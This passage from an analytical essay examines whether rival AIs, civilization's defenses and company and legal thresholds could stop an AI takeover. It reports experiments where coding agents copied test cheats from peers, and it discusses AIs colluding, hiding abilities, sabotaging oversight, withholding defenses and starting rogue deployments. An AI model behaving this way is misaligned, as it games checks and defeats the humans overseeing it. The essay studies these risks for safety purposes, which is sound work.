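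Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. The evidence is that they copied the same cheat far more often when it was labelled "accepted". The example also gave agents a method, since it was the only code in view that passed every test. That would explain why many agents copied cheats that had been rejected.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. When 64 planted honest agents posted warnings instead of staying silent, cheating reached only 12%. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so the habit did not last in these networks. In a separate experiment, where the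 second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated on it after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record.

The agents' choices were not independent, which is worrying for anyone who counts other AIs as checks. Suppose that a takeover needs four AIs, and that each has a 7% chance of joining. If they decide independently, all four will join about once in 42,000 cases. If the first has a 7% chance and each of the others follows it 94% of the time, all four will join about once in 17. These figures are not estimates of the real risk, because an agent's readiness to cheat on a programming test is weak evidence of its readiness to join a takeover. But they show that three extra rivals may add little protection if they tend to follow the first.

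Some results were more encouraging. The AI reviewer, which ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed, approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Its results suggest that rivals from different developers may be better checks than copies of one model, although it was the only Anthropic model in the experiments. Vaid also cites Hu and colleagues, who found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

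When one member of a team had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. One warning reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat, so an honest AI may be a good check only if it speaks up early.

None of this is planned collusion. The agents did not agree on a goal, hide anything from each other's overseers or depend on one another to succeed, and each cheated to pass its own test. Persuasion did not seem to matter. When the cheater posted a message recommending its method, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. In Carlsmith's terms, the experiments are closer to correlation than to coordination. They are evidence that AIs can misbehave together without conspiring, but they can't settle whether more capable AIs would conspire. Vaid also planted the first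 cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test.

### When rivals belong in the comparison class

Rivals belong in a system's comparison class if they are close to it in strength, would oppose it and could act in time.

How close in capability the rivals must be depends on the task. GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to reconstruct the July attack, scored roughly nine points below GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attackers' models, on Epoch AI's index. It was good enough to reconstruct the attack but might not have been able to stop the agents while they were inside. Several weaker rivals acting together can also make up for a modest gap, as in the worked example. The relevant comparison is between the best systems on each side, including unreleased ones, on the skills that the attack and the defense require.

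Willingness is harder to establish, and a rival can lack it without being misaligned, as the commercial models that refused to help Hugging Face did. Developers could measure willingness more directly by showing an AI another system's misconduct and recording whether it joins in, does nothing or reports it. Vaid's experiments do this for a minor offense. An AI that behaves well in such a test might still act differently given a real chance to share in a takeover, so the test would be better at identifying unwilling rivals than at confirming willing ones.

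How much time a rival AI has to catch up depends on how the leading system plans to take over. A rival that is three months behind can catch up if the takeover requires years of building factories, but it would have to stop a week-long attack with the abilities it already has.

A rival that notices an attack in time must also be able to stop it. Vaid cites a case that Paglieri and colleagues observed, in which agents reported a cheat to their group but lacked the tools to stop it from spreading. A rival in that position is useful only if someone with more authority acts on its report.

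## Compared with civilization's AI-assisted capacity

A rival AI that can report an attack but can't stop it needs help from somebody who can, such as a network operator, a court or an army. The widest comparison class includes all of these, along with the AI that works for them. If one AI, or a group of AIs acting together, exceeded their combined capacity, nobody would be left to stop it. The attacking group might include AIs that people were counting on for defense, as in Carlsmith's coordination advantage.

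Nobody can measure this threshold directly without a real catastrophe. Researchers can measure parts of it, such as how long a new virus spreads undetected or how many organizations have installed a security fix. Those measurements describe current defenses, but most arguments that civilization would win are about total capacity, and depend on what people could build with AI's help before a sufficiently dangerous AI arrived.

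### Christiano's argument that weaker AIs come first

In Yudkowsky's stories, an AI appears that can build nanotechnology and overpower humanity, and one failure to align it kills everyone. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that this would happen if someone magically handed people such an AI, but he thinks developers will get there through a series of weaker systems (disagreement 2). By the time an AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he writes, other AIs will have radically advanced human research or will already have killed people "in more boring ways". Either way, he expects the nanotechnology-building AI to arrive in a very different world from today's.

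Some of that difference would come from research on alignment (disagreement 7). Christiano expects AIs to suggest ideas, find problems with those ideas and propose changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double that pace, they should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal. He therefore rejects the argument that self-improvement would quickly carry AI into the lethal range while alignment research stood still. He accepts that the problem remains, because it isn't obvious that AIs will solve alignment if people can't.

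Yudkowsky thinks survival probably requires a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that prevents anyone else from building a lethal AI. Christiano's disagreement 5 is that many smaller contributions from aligned AIs could be enough. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

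Free energy here means easy gains that nobody has taken yet, such as badly guarded servers or openings for profitable businesses. Suppose a hostile AI must double its computing power ten times before it can challenge the world's defenders. If free energy is plentiful and each doubling takes a week, it needs ten weeks. If earlier AIs have already secured the servers and started the businesses, each doubling might take two months, for a total of 20 months. The defenders would gain well over a year, even if they were no better at fighting the AI.

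### What the argument assumes

The argument depends above all on AI progress being gradual. Christiano expects AIs to improve themselves by doing research much as people do and to get steadily better at it, with no special point at which an AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself". If there is such a point, the helpful weaker systems might exist for only a few weeks before a dangerous one replaces them.

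Even gradual progress could be fast. Christiano expects that once AI has a large impact on the world, it will take years to transform the world beyond recognition, with a real chance that it takes only months. Many defenses would be hard to build in a few months, even with excellent designs.

Developers must also be able to see what their AIs can do. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities until it can attack. Christiano replies that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, and that this training weeds out any AI that holds back. Before an AI is capable of nanotechnology, then, other AIs should already have done something slightly less impressive. This argument seems convincing for tasks that developers set and score, but less so for a defensive invention that nobody has thought to ask for.

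The other large assumption is that people will widely use the weaker systems for defense. Christiano himself is doubtful. He thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond unproductively even if everyone agreed that AI was dangerous. In 2019 he gave humanity a 50% chance of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and the COVID pandemic lowered his confidence.

He also thinks that an AI catastrophe could well be an abrupt coup with little opportunity for resistance. In his view, less than a year might separate a world where AI only does research from one with AI-controlled killer robots everywhere. His argument is good evidence against the idea that the world would stay unchanged until a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that the defenders would win.

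### Buterin on disease

In 2025 Buterin applied similar reasoning to the pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*. In that ending, an AI called Consensus-1 quietly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill most of the survivors. Buterin asks whether this attack would work in a world with such advanced technology, leaving aside whether AI will progress that fast or turn out misaligned.

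He relies again on his point that the second-strongest AI in such a world would be near-magical too. He finds it implausible that people who can already cure aging would lack a wearable device that makes and injects protection against new infections and poisons.

The attack also depends on nobody noticing the infections. Ordinary PCR tests detect only known genetic sequences, but Buterin expects sensors that can detect unfamiliar ones in the environment. These would also detect agents that are dangerous only in combination. He thinks such sensors, together with better air quality, faster detection of infections and stronger immune systems, make a clean victory for the AI unlikely.

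He accepts that a biological war between AIs would still be extremely dangerous. His estimates don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules). He argues that neither could win as suddenly as the scenario's weapon, so people would have time to respond.

Kokotajlo agreed with much of this. He thought a real takeover would probably be messier than the scenario, and that a friendly rival superintelligence could deploy countermeasures against any particular attack in time, but he doubted there would be such a rival. Another commenter guessed that fewer than 1% of people would prepare. The attacker could also sell filters that stop every virus except its own, and keep a list of everyone who used other protection.

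Abram Demski objected that a superintelligence would probably have a better plan than any that people can think of, so defeating one plan proves little. This is a fair criticism of replies that address only the weapon in the scenario. It applies less to broad defenses such as clean air, which protects against a wide range of airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has imagined. Clean air still wouldn't protect against attacks that spread by other routes.

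### Buterin on hacking

Buterin expects computer security to strongly favor defenders in the long run, and admits that this is more optimistic than the usual view among experts. If only the attacker has a superhuman bug finder, it will find plenty of bugs. Once developers have one too, they can run it on their code before release and fix whatever it finds, leaving the attacker little to find.

He expects some bugs to survive because people's intentions are hard to specify, and others because companies would rather add features to unimportant software than remove every flaw. He thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. Hardware would need similar checks, and he hopes manufacturers will build verification into how they make critical parts. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't produce code without serious flaws, superintelligence must be much less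 powerful than the scenario assumes.

That last remark holds only if the copies work for the defenders. The evidence for the long-run trend is also thin, because Buterin's graph of falling bug rates comes from a survey that an AI tool compiled. His argument works best for new software. Older software keeps running for years, and a fix can help attackers until everyone has installed it, as in the earlier example of an AI that worked out attacks on Firefox from security fixes.

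### Buterin on persuasion

Defenses don't help if an AI can persuade people not to build them. Buterin imagines an AI convincing the public that anyone preparing a defense is a criminal. He proposes giving people AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an analyzer that is only slightly less capable. An early and very modest example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Buterin also thinks a more fragmented internet would help, because no single persuader could dominate it so easily.

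He accepts that supplying everyone in time would be very difficult. But everything important in the scenario happens within one election cycle, so equipping politicians, civil servants and programmers at a few companies might be enough.

Kokotajlo asked where those people would get their analyzers. In *AI 2027*, the only serious rival to OpenBrain, the fictional leading American company, is DeepCent, a Chinese company that raced just as hard and whose AI is also misaligned. American leaders wouldn't trust a DeepCent analyzer, and Kokotajlo thinks they would be right. He invited Buterin to write an alternative scenario, but predicted it would have trouble because nobody would be able to build the analyzers until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

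An analyzer might not need to be nearly as capable as the persuader, since checking a claim can be easier than inventing one. That would help with a false report that someone can look up, but much less with the claim that matters most in the scenario, that OpenBrain's AI is trustworthy.

### Concentrated power, short leads and slow factories

Most of Kokotajlo's objections depend on how many independent developers are left. He thinks a world could be full of cures and still be unable to defend itself. In his version of 2028, the leading AIs and their companies buy, join or crush their competitors. New technology keeps arriving, but nearly all of it comes from the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent. If those two make a deal, everyone else loses access to the best defenders.

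Even the close competition that Kokotajlo hoped for would help only if at least one company had an aligned AI. He expects aligning an AI properly would delay a company by more than three months, so the aligned AI would fall behind the others.

Davidson was less worried about a six-month lag, because physical construction takes years. But slow construction also holds back the defenders. Suppose each side builds robots that build more robots, and the defender starts with as many robots as the attacker did, but six months later. The defender's disadvantage then depends on how quickly the robots multiply.

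| Time for each side to double its robots | Defender's robots as a share of the attacker's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 71% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 25% |
| 1 month | less than 2% |

These shares stay the same however long the buildup lasts. A defender with 71% as many robots might well hold out, since defending territory is often easier than taking it, but one with 2% would almost certainly lose. Davidson's optimism therefore depends on factories growing slowly. It also depends on a takeover needing factories, since a fast attack on computer networks would be over before a six-month lag had closed.

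Physical force also limits what good security can achieve. In Kokotajlo's example, France might protect its power grid and networks from superintelligent hackers, but it would still have to defeat Consensus-1's army of robots and drones, supplied by factories in both the United States and China. He therefore accepts that countermeasures could prevent an instant total victory, but not that they would win the war.

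Lukas Finnveden suggested that a government could buy military AI from several companies, so that no single system controlled all its forces. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could do this but didn't expect it to, because using several suppliers would slow the country down in a race with China, its leaders would already believe that OpenBrain's AIs were aligned, and those AIs would be superhuman lobbyists. Having several suppliers wouldn't help if all their AIs were misaligned and joined forces, which Finnveden feared could happen.

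Davidson concluded from Buterin's view that if second-place AIs can defend the world, it is much better for one company to solve alignment than for none to. That is a reason not to merge all the AI projects into one. Kokotajlo also worries about the assumption that a single dominant AI is the only way forward, though he would prefer international coordination on AGI development.

### When the attackers design the defenses

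Demski's main objection, that misaligned AIs could withhold the defenses people ask them for, would still apply if there were more developers. He pointed out that even hundreds of developers would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so their systems might have the same faults.

Davidson had hoped that staff would notice if an AI left out good ideas. Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI today. Many people don't want any company to gain great power without accountability, and outside experts could list reforms that would prevent it. He argued that OpenAI isn't carrying out most of those reforms, yet this causes no scandal because people disagree about what it should do. A misaligned AI could benefit from similar disagreement among its developer's staff.

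Finnveden thought the analogy underrated the staff. He said a company united in wanting defenses would be like the US government and most of civil society pressing OpenAI together, which would have a substantial effect. The staff can also retrain the AI, which the public cannot do to OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded this exception, so whether people get the defenses they ask for may depend on whether they distrust the AI early enough.

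People could also offer one AI a reward for exposing the others. Davidson argued that humans have an advantage here because they can make such offers through legal institutions they intend to keep. AIs planning a coup are already breaking the law and lying, so they have less reason to trust each other's promises, much as revolutionaries often turn on one another. Finnveden supported trying this but thought it less than 50% likely that people would make a generous enough offer, even if it would prevent a takeover. Davidson replied that a few people could make one without waiting for everyone to agree.

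### Defenses that nobody builds in time

Yudkowsky's question about defensive AI, which he illustrated with AI-induced psychosis, is based partly on the response to past disasters. He pointed out that even COVID did not lead governments to shut down gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities, let alone produce massive investment in fast defenses before the next pandemic. He doubts that people who neglect defenses after a disaster will build them before one.

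Buterin drew a different lesson from COVID in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He called COVID a maximally bad political challenge because it was only a medium-bad medical one. He thought that if it had killed 45% of those it infected, everyone would have agreed to close everything down in January and February 2020. He also noted that people developed powerful vaccines within a year.

Buterin may be right about frightened people, but the weapon in *AI 2027* makes nobody ill until it has infected almost everyone, so people would become afraid too late. A vaccine that arrives within a year wouldn't help either. People would need to have detectors in place before they had any visible reason to be afraid, and Yudkowsky doubts they will prepare that way.

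### Attacks that good practice would have stopped

Computer security is a real-world test of how much capacity goes unused, because attackers began using AI agents widely in the autumn of 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already judged it almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would help attackers exploit known flaws and would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

On November 24, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described developments since September. The agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers use software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, much of it designed for security teams to test their own defenses. They combine it with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. One of these tools, Artex,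 was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

The agency found that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. So total capacity was sufficient, but many organizations hadn't used it.

AI makes small gaps in security more dangerous. The NCSC says the agents search exhaustively, as well as quickly and cheaply. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines on the internet and has secured 990 of them. A human intruder with time to try 50 at random has about a 40% chance of finding a weak one. An agent that tries all 1,000 is certain to find all ten. The same 99% coverage therefore protects the company much less against the agent than against the human.

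The finding is limited evidence about civilization as a whole. The NCSC can count only the attacks it knows about, and it says current tools are noisy and easy to detect, though that might change if future tools prioritize stealth. The tools' users were criminals and state-sponsored groups, often running cheap models, so we can infer little from the finding about how defenders would do against a misaligned frontier AI.

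A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned of much stronger attackers. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range (a simulated network for practicing attacks) built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Few organizations work that quickly, so the standard of "good practice" is becoming harder to meet.

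### Why defenders are slower to use AI

AI has helped defenders find and fix flaws at a record pace. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Buterin predicted this process. Organizations still have to install the fixes, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes many organizations' exposure to "tech on the cheap".

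Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an attack works, whereas a successful defense often produces no signal. A failed attack may also do the attacker almost no harm, but a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that a human must weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

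The speed of human decisions therefore limits usable capacity, however capable the defensive AI becomes. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarizing intelligence for analysts, and judging riskier ones partly by how easily people can reverse them. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon nevertheless warned organizations not to wait for defensive agents, because the problem of making them safe enough to act without supervision was still unsolved.

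### The rise in breaches in Japan

Japan's privacy regulator counts cases of unauthorized access to personal information. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the regulator's figures, from which one can calculate daily averages.

| Period | Reported breaches | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6 |
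| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| October 1–16, 2026 | 830 | 52 |

Companies reported breaches five times as often in early October as in September. The cumulative count of people affected since April is 260 million, about twice Japan's population, because it includes many people more than once. The real number may be higher, since the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms.

The regulator's figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, and *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes a wave of AI-powered attacks across both countries. The timing fits the British findings. But the dates are when breaches were reported, so some may have happened earlier, and one flaw in a shared supplier could produce many reports at once.

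The Japanese figures also count only successful attacks, so they can't establish whether defense is improving relative to offense. If attackers tried ten times as often and breaches rose fivefold, defenders would be stopping a larger share than before, though people would still be much worse off. The data do show that the defenses in use failed to prevent a sharp rise in breaches. The government promised a package of emergency measures on October 30, after most of the counted damage had occurred.

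None of this brought Japan close to an irrecoverable catastrophe. Companies can replace passwords and rebuild systems, so people can learn from these failures. A society might lose many small contests like these and still be far from being disempowered.

### The case for resilience

If so much capacity goes unused, improving it may be one of the cheaper ways to raise this danger threshold. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) for a broad portfolio of defenses in which alignment is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and think it must become central. Unlike alignment, resilience doesn't require knowing which AI will cause harm. A hospital that can run without its network is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a hostile state or a misaligned AI.

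They also argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, more than the speed of progress in AI's capabilities will. They contrast this with the belief that superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks. If they are right, a takeover that needs factories, contracts and armies will be slow, which supports Davidson's side.

But the same bottlenecks slow defense. A company must test a patch and get approval to install it, while a hacker can attack without permission. Slow institutions therefore give people more time to respond to a gradual takeover, but they also delay the response to a quick attack, which makes resilience more urgent but no easier to achieve.

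Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core of US critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. A power company that depends on AI may respond better to an ordinary storm but be more vulnerable if the AI fails.

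Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about how much resilience can protect society. Buterin wants more effort to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central system of surveillance and control. Kokotajlo points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since making everyone wear body armor isn't practical. He thinks it may be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned, but not the most powerful ones. Most societies use both approaches against crime, and protecting software and indoor air looks more practical than defending against armies of drones.

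### When this comparison is reassuring

Civilization's capacity justifies confidence about a given harm only if the defenses are already working when the attack begins, or the attack is slow enough for people to build them. People can check this in advance. For example, a city can count the buildings with good air filters, and a government can measure how many hours its agencies take to install an urgent software fix. A promising design or a large budget should add little confidence until it improves numbers like these.

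Many separate parties must also hold this capacity, so that no single company, government or AI can switch it off. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents because it had its own monitoring, and it would have been much worse off relying on OpenAI's. Buterin wants AI capabilities to spread for this reason, although he doesn't think it justifies speeding up the development of the most advanced systems.

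Wider access to AI also helps attackers. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) reports that the model size needed to reach a given benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. Puri estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, fraud and blackmail campaigns, and found that criminals could run nearly all of them on consumer hardware. The estimates assume that small models are good enough for these campaigns, which Puri acknowledges nobody has fully proved. Legitimate work such as protein research needs more computing power than these campaigns, so governments couldn't stop attackers by restricting chips without also hurting researchers and businesses. Wide access is therefore reassuring only if defenders use it at least as well as attackers do, and the evidence on this from autumn 2026 is not encouraging.

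Finally, the defending AIs must actually defend people when needed. This condition is the hardest to check, and meeting the other two can't make up for failing it. Spreading AIs across a hundred countries achieves little if they share a fault that keeps them from resisting a takeover. People can rely less on trusting the AIs by favoring defenses they can test themselves. Engineers can measure how many particles an air filter removes without knowing the goals of the AI that designed it, but they have no comparable test for an AI that commands a drone fleet.

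## The comparisons built into company and government thresholds

An AI developer's duties depend on thresholds that the company or a legislature set in advance, such as the point at which a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. These rules rarely mention how well civilization could defend itself. Each threshold contains a comparison, often unstated, that determines how useful the threshold will remain as models and defenses improve.

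The main company documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind has a similar Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies match safeguards to a model's level of capability.

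| What the company compares the model with | Example | What happens over time |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed task | Anthropic: helping people with "basic technical backgrounds" make chemical or biological weapons | The threshold stays put whether defenses improve or decay |
| Well-defended computers | OpenAI: automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | It rises if the targets improve |
| The developer's own safeguards | Anthropic: sabotage that makes a later catastrophe irreversibly more likely | It rises with better monitoring and falls as staff give AI more access |
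| The developer's own staff | Anthropic: replacing all its researchers | It changes as the company does |
| Past progress | Google DeepMind, in 2025: AI progress well above its historical rate | It depends on which years count as the past |
| Competitors | OpenAI: possible changes to safeguards if a rival releases a similar system without them | Everyone's standard can fall together |

### Fixed tasks

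Anthropic's lowest weapons threshold covers models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The threshold would stay the same if DNA firms screened orders better or a government closed its disease monitoring.

A clause about help also needs a baseline, because a model helps only relative to what people could do without it. OpenAI's equivalent clause uses the tools available in 2021. For entirely new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline lets a company detect a large increase that builds up in small steps. Suppose each new model after 2023 adds 3 percentage points to a novice's chance of success, and a company counts a 10-point increase as significant. The fourth model crosses the threshold if the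 company compares it with 2023 tools, because the total increase is then 12 points, but no model would ever cross it if the company compared each one only with its predecessor.

Once a model crosses a threshold, the recommended response is less rigid. Anthropic thinks a developer should argue that people "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. In principle, that argument could include society's defenses, but nearly all the measures Anthropic lists are the developer's own, such as filters and protection of the weights. One exception is its plan to advise policymakers on early detection of, and response to, the most worrying new weapons.

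### Hardened targets

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented new routes. In cybersecurity, one way to reach High is to automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, and one way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, then an upcoming model, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

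If "hardened" means hardened by the standards of the day, this threshold is relative. A model that crossed it in 2026 might no longer do so after defenders had spent a year using AI to fix flaws.

But most organizations aren't well defended, as the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 showed. A threshold based on well-defended systems therefore reflects civilization's total capacity better than its usable capacity, and a model well below that threshold can still cause a wave of break-ins.

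According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that could reliably fool its overseers but was poor at hacking would not trigger those safeguards.

### The developer's own safeguards

Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. Such a system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, when directed toward that goal. Anthropic is thinking mainly of AI used inside AI companies, where a system could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

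Of the company thresholds, this one comes closest to comparing an AI with its overseers. Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, so what counts as dangerous depends on what the overseers can catch. METR found that agents at four companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, which is the same kind of risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies this threshold to the company's own models. It claims that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. For severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, it calls prevention only "somewhat likely", but it considers such misalignment very unlikely to exist. In this worst case, Anthropic therefore relies more on its models being aligned than on its ability to stop them.

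### The developer's own staff

In 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold.

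Under the current version, a model crosses the threshold if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost. That is a much higher bar. Suppose AI does 95% of the research work almost instantly, and people do the other 5% at their old speed. With enough computing power, the same staff could finish up to 20 times as much, but the AI still couldn't replace all of them. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is lower. A model reaches it if it would help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

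An AI outperforming the researchers is mainly a sign that AI capability may soon grow faster. It doesn't make the AI dangerous in the way that outperforming a security team does, because the researchers aren't trying to stop it. But researchers also do much of the oversight, and Anthropic expects that by this stage AI might be producing much of the analysis behind its risk assessments. It recommends that developers then consider whether AI has manipulated the key evidence.

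### Past progress

A model can also cross Anthropic's research threshold by helping to double the pace of AI progress. This means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one, which is different from making researchers twice as productive. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms normally make training 9 times as effective in a year. At double the pace, training would become 81 times as effective (9 × 9) in a year.

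Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a similar level, for AI that has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time an equivalent improvement took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

The baseline matters here too. If progress speeds up by 40% a year, it is never twice as fast as the year before, but after three years it is 2.7 times as fast as at the start. Anthropic avoids this problem by using as its baseline the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research.

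In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold does not apply if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. This is reasonable, because defenders have to keep up with the actual pace of progress, whatever causes it. But by the same reasoning, it is odd that a doubling counts only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it. A doubling caused by a large increase in the supply of chips would leave defenders just as little time. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating rate, and concedes that this has been difficult to define.

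### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

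A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a terrorist can go to the least protected model, so strict safeguards on all the others may prevent little harm. But if several companies reason this way, they can keep weakening their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 90%. The first company could drop to 91% and still be more protective than its rival, although nine times as many requests would get through as before. If a newcomer then appeared at 80%, both could drop to 81%. At each step, a company could say that it was adding little to the existing risk.

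Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) raised the same concern in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which examined the frameworks of twelve companies. Several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken collectively. The researchers argue that this weakening would be easier to see if companies stated the greatest probability and severity of harm they would accept, but all twelve scored below 25% on defining these limits.

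The argument for relaxing safeguards also fits misuse much better than misalignment. A rival's unprotected model gives a terrorist an alternative, but it doesn't make another company's misaligned AI less able to cause harm. If the rival's model is misaligned too, the two might cooperate.

Anthropic has changed its position on competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's 2023 policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its remaining commitments to delay apply to models that cross the automated-research threshold.

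| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk contained | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| Close competitors, some with weak safeguards | No commitment to delay, although it says it would strongly consider a pause |

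The last situation seems the most likely, since the best model has typically held its lead for about seven weeks. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to know which one it is in. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' systems are risky anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, must approve the decision. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These rules would make a collective decline harder to overlook, though they don't prevent one.

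### Thresholds in law

Legislators have mostly preferred thresholds that are easy to measure. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. These thresholds are also fixed, so as methods improve, developers can build more capable models without reaching them. Neither threshold depends on how strong defenses are.

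The European law also compares models with their rivals, defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On that definition alone, a model could stop qualifying because better ones had appeared, even though it could still cause as much harm as before.

Both laws also draw on the companies' own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can comply with the European rules by signing a code of practice that requires a framework meeting certain criteria. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that loosens its framework may therefore leave California with less to enforce.

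### Limiting the deployment instead

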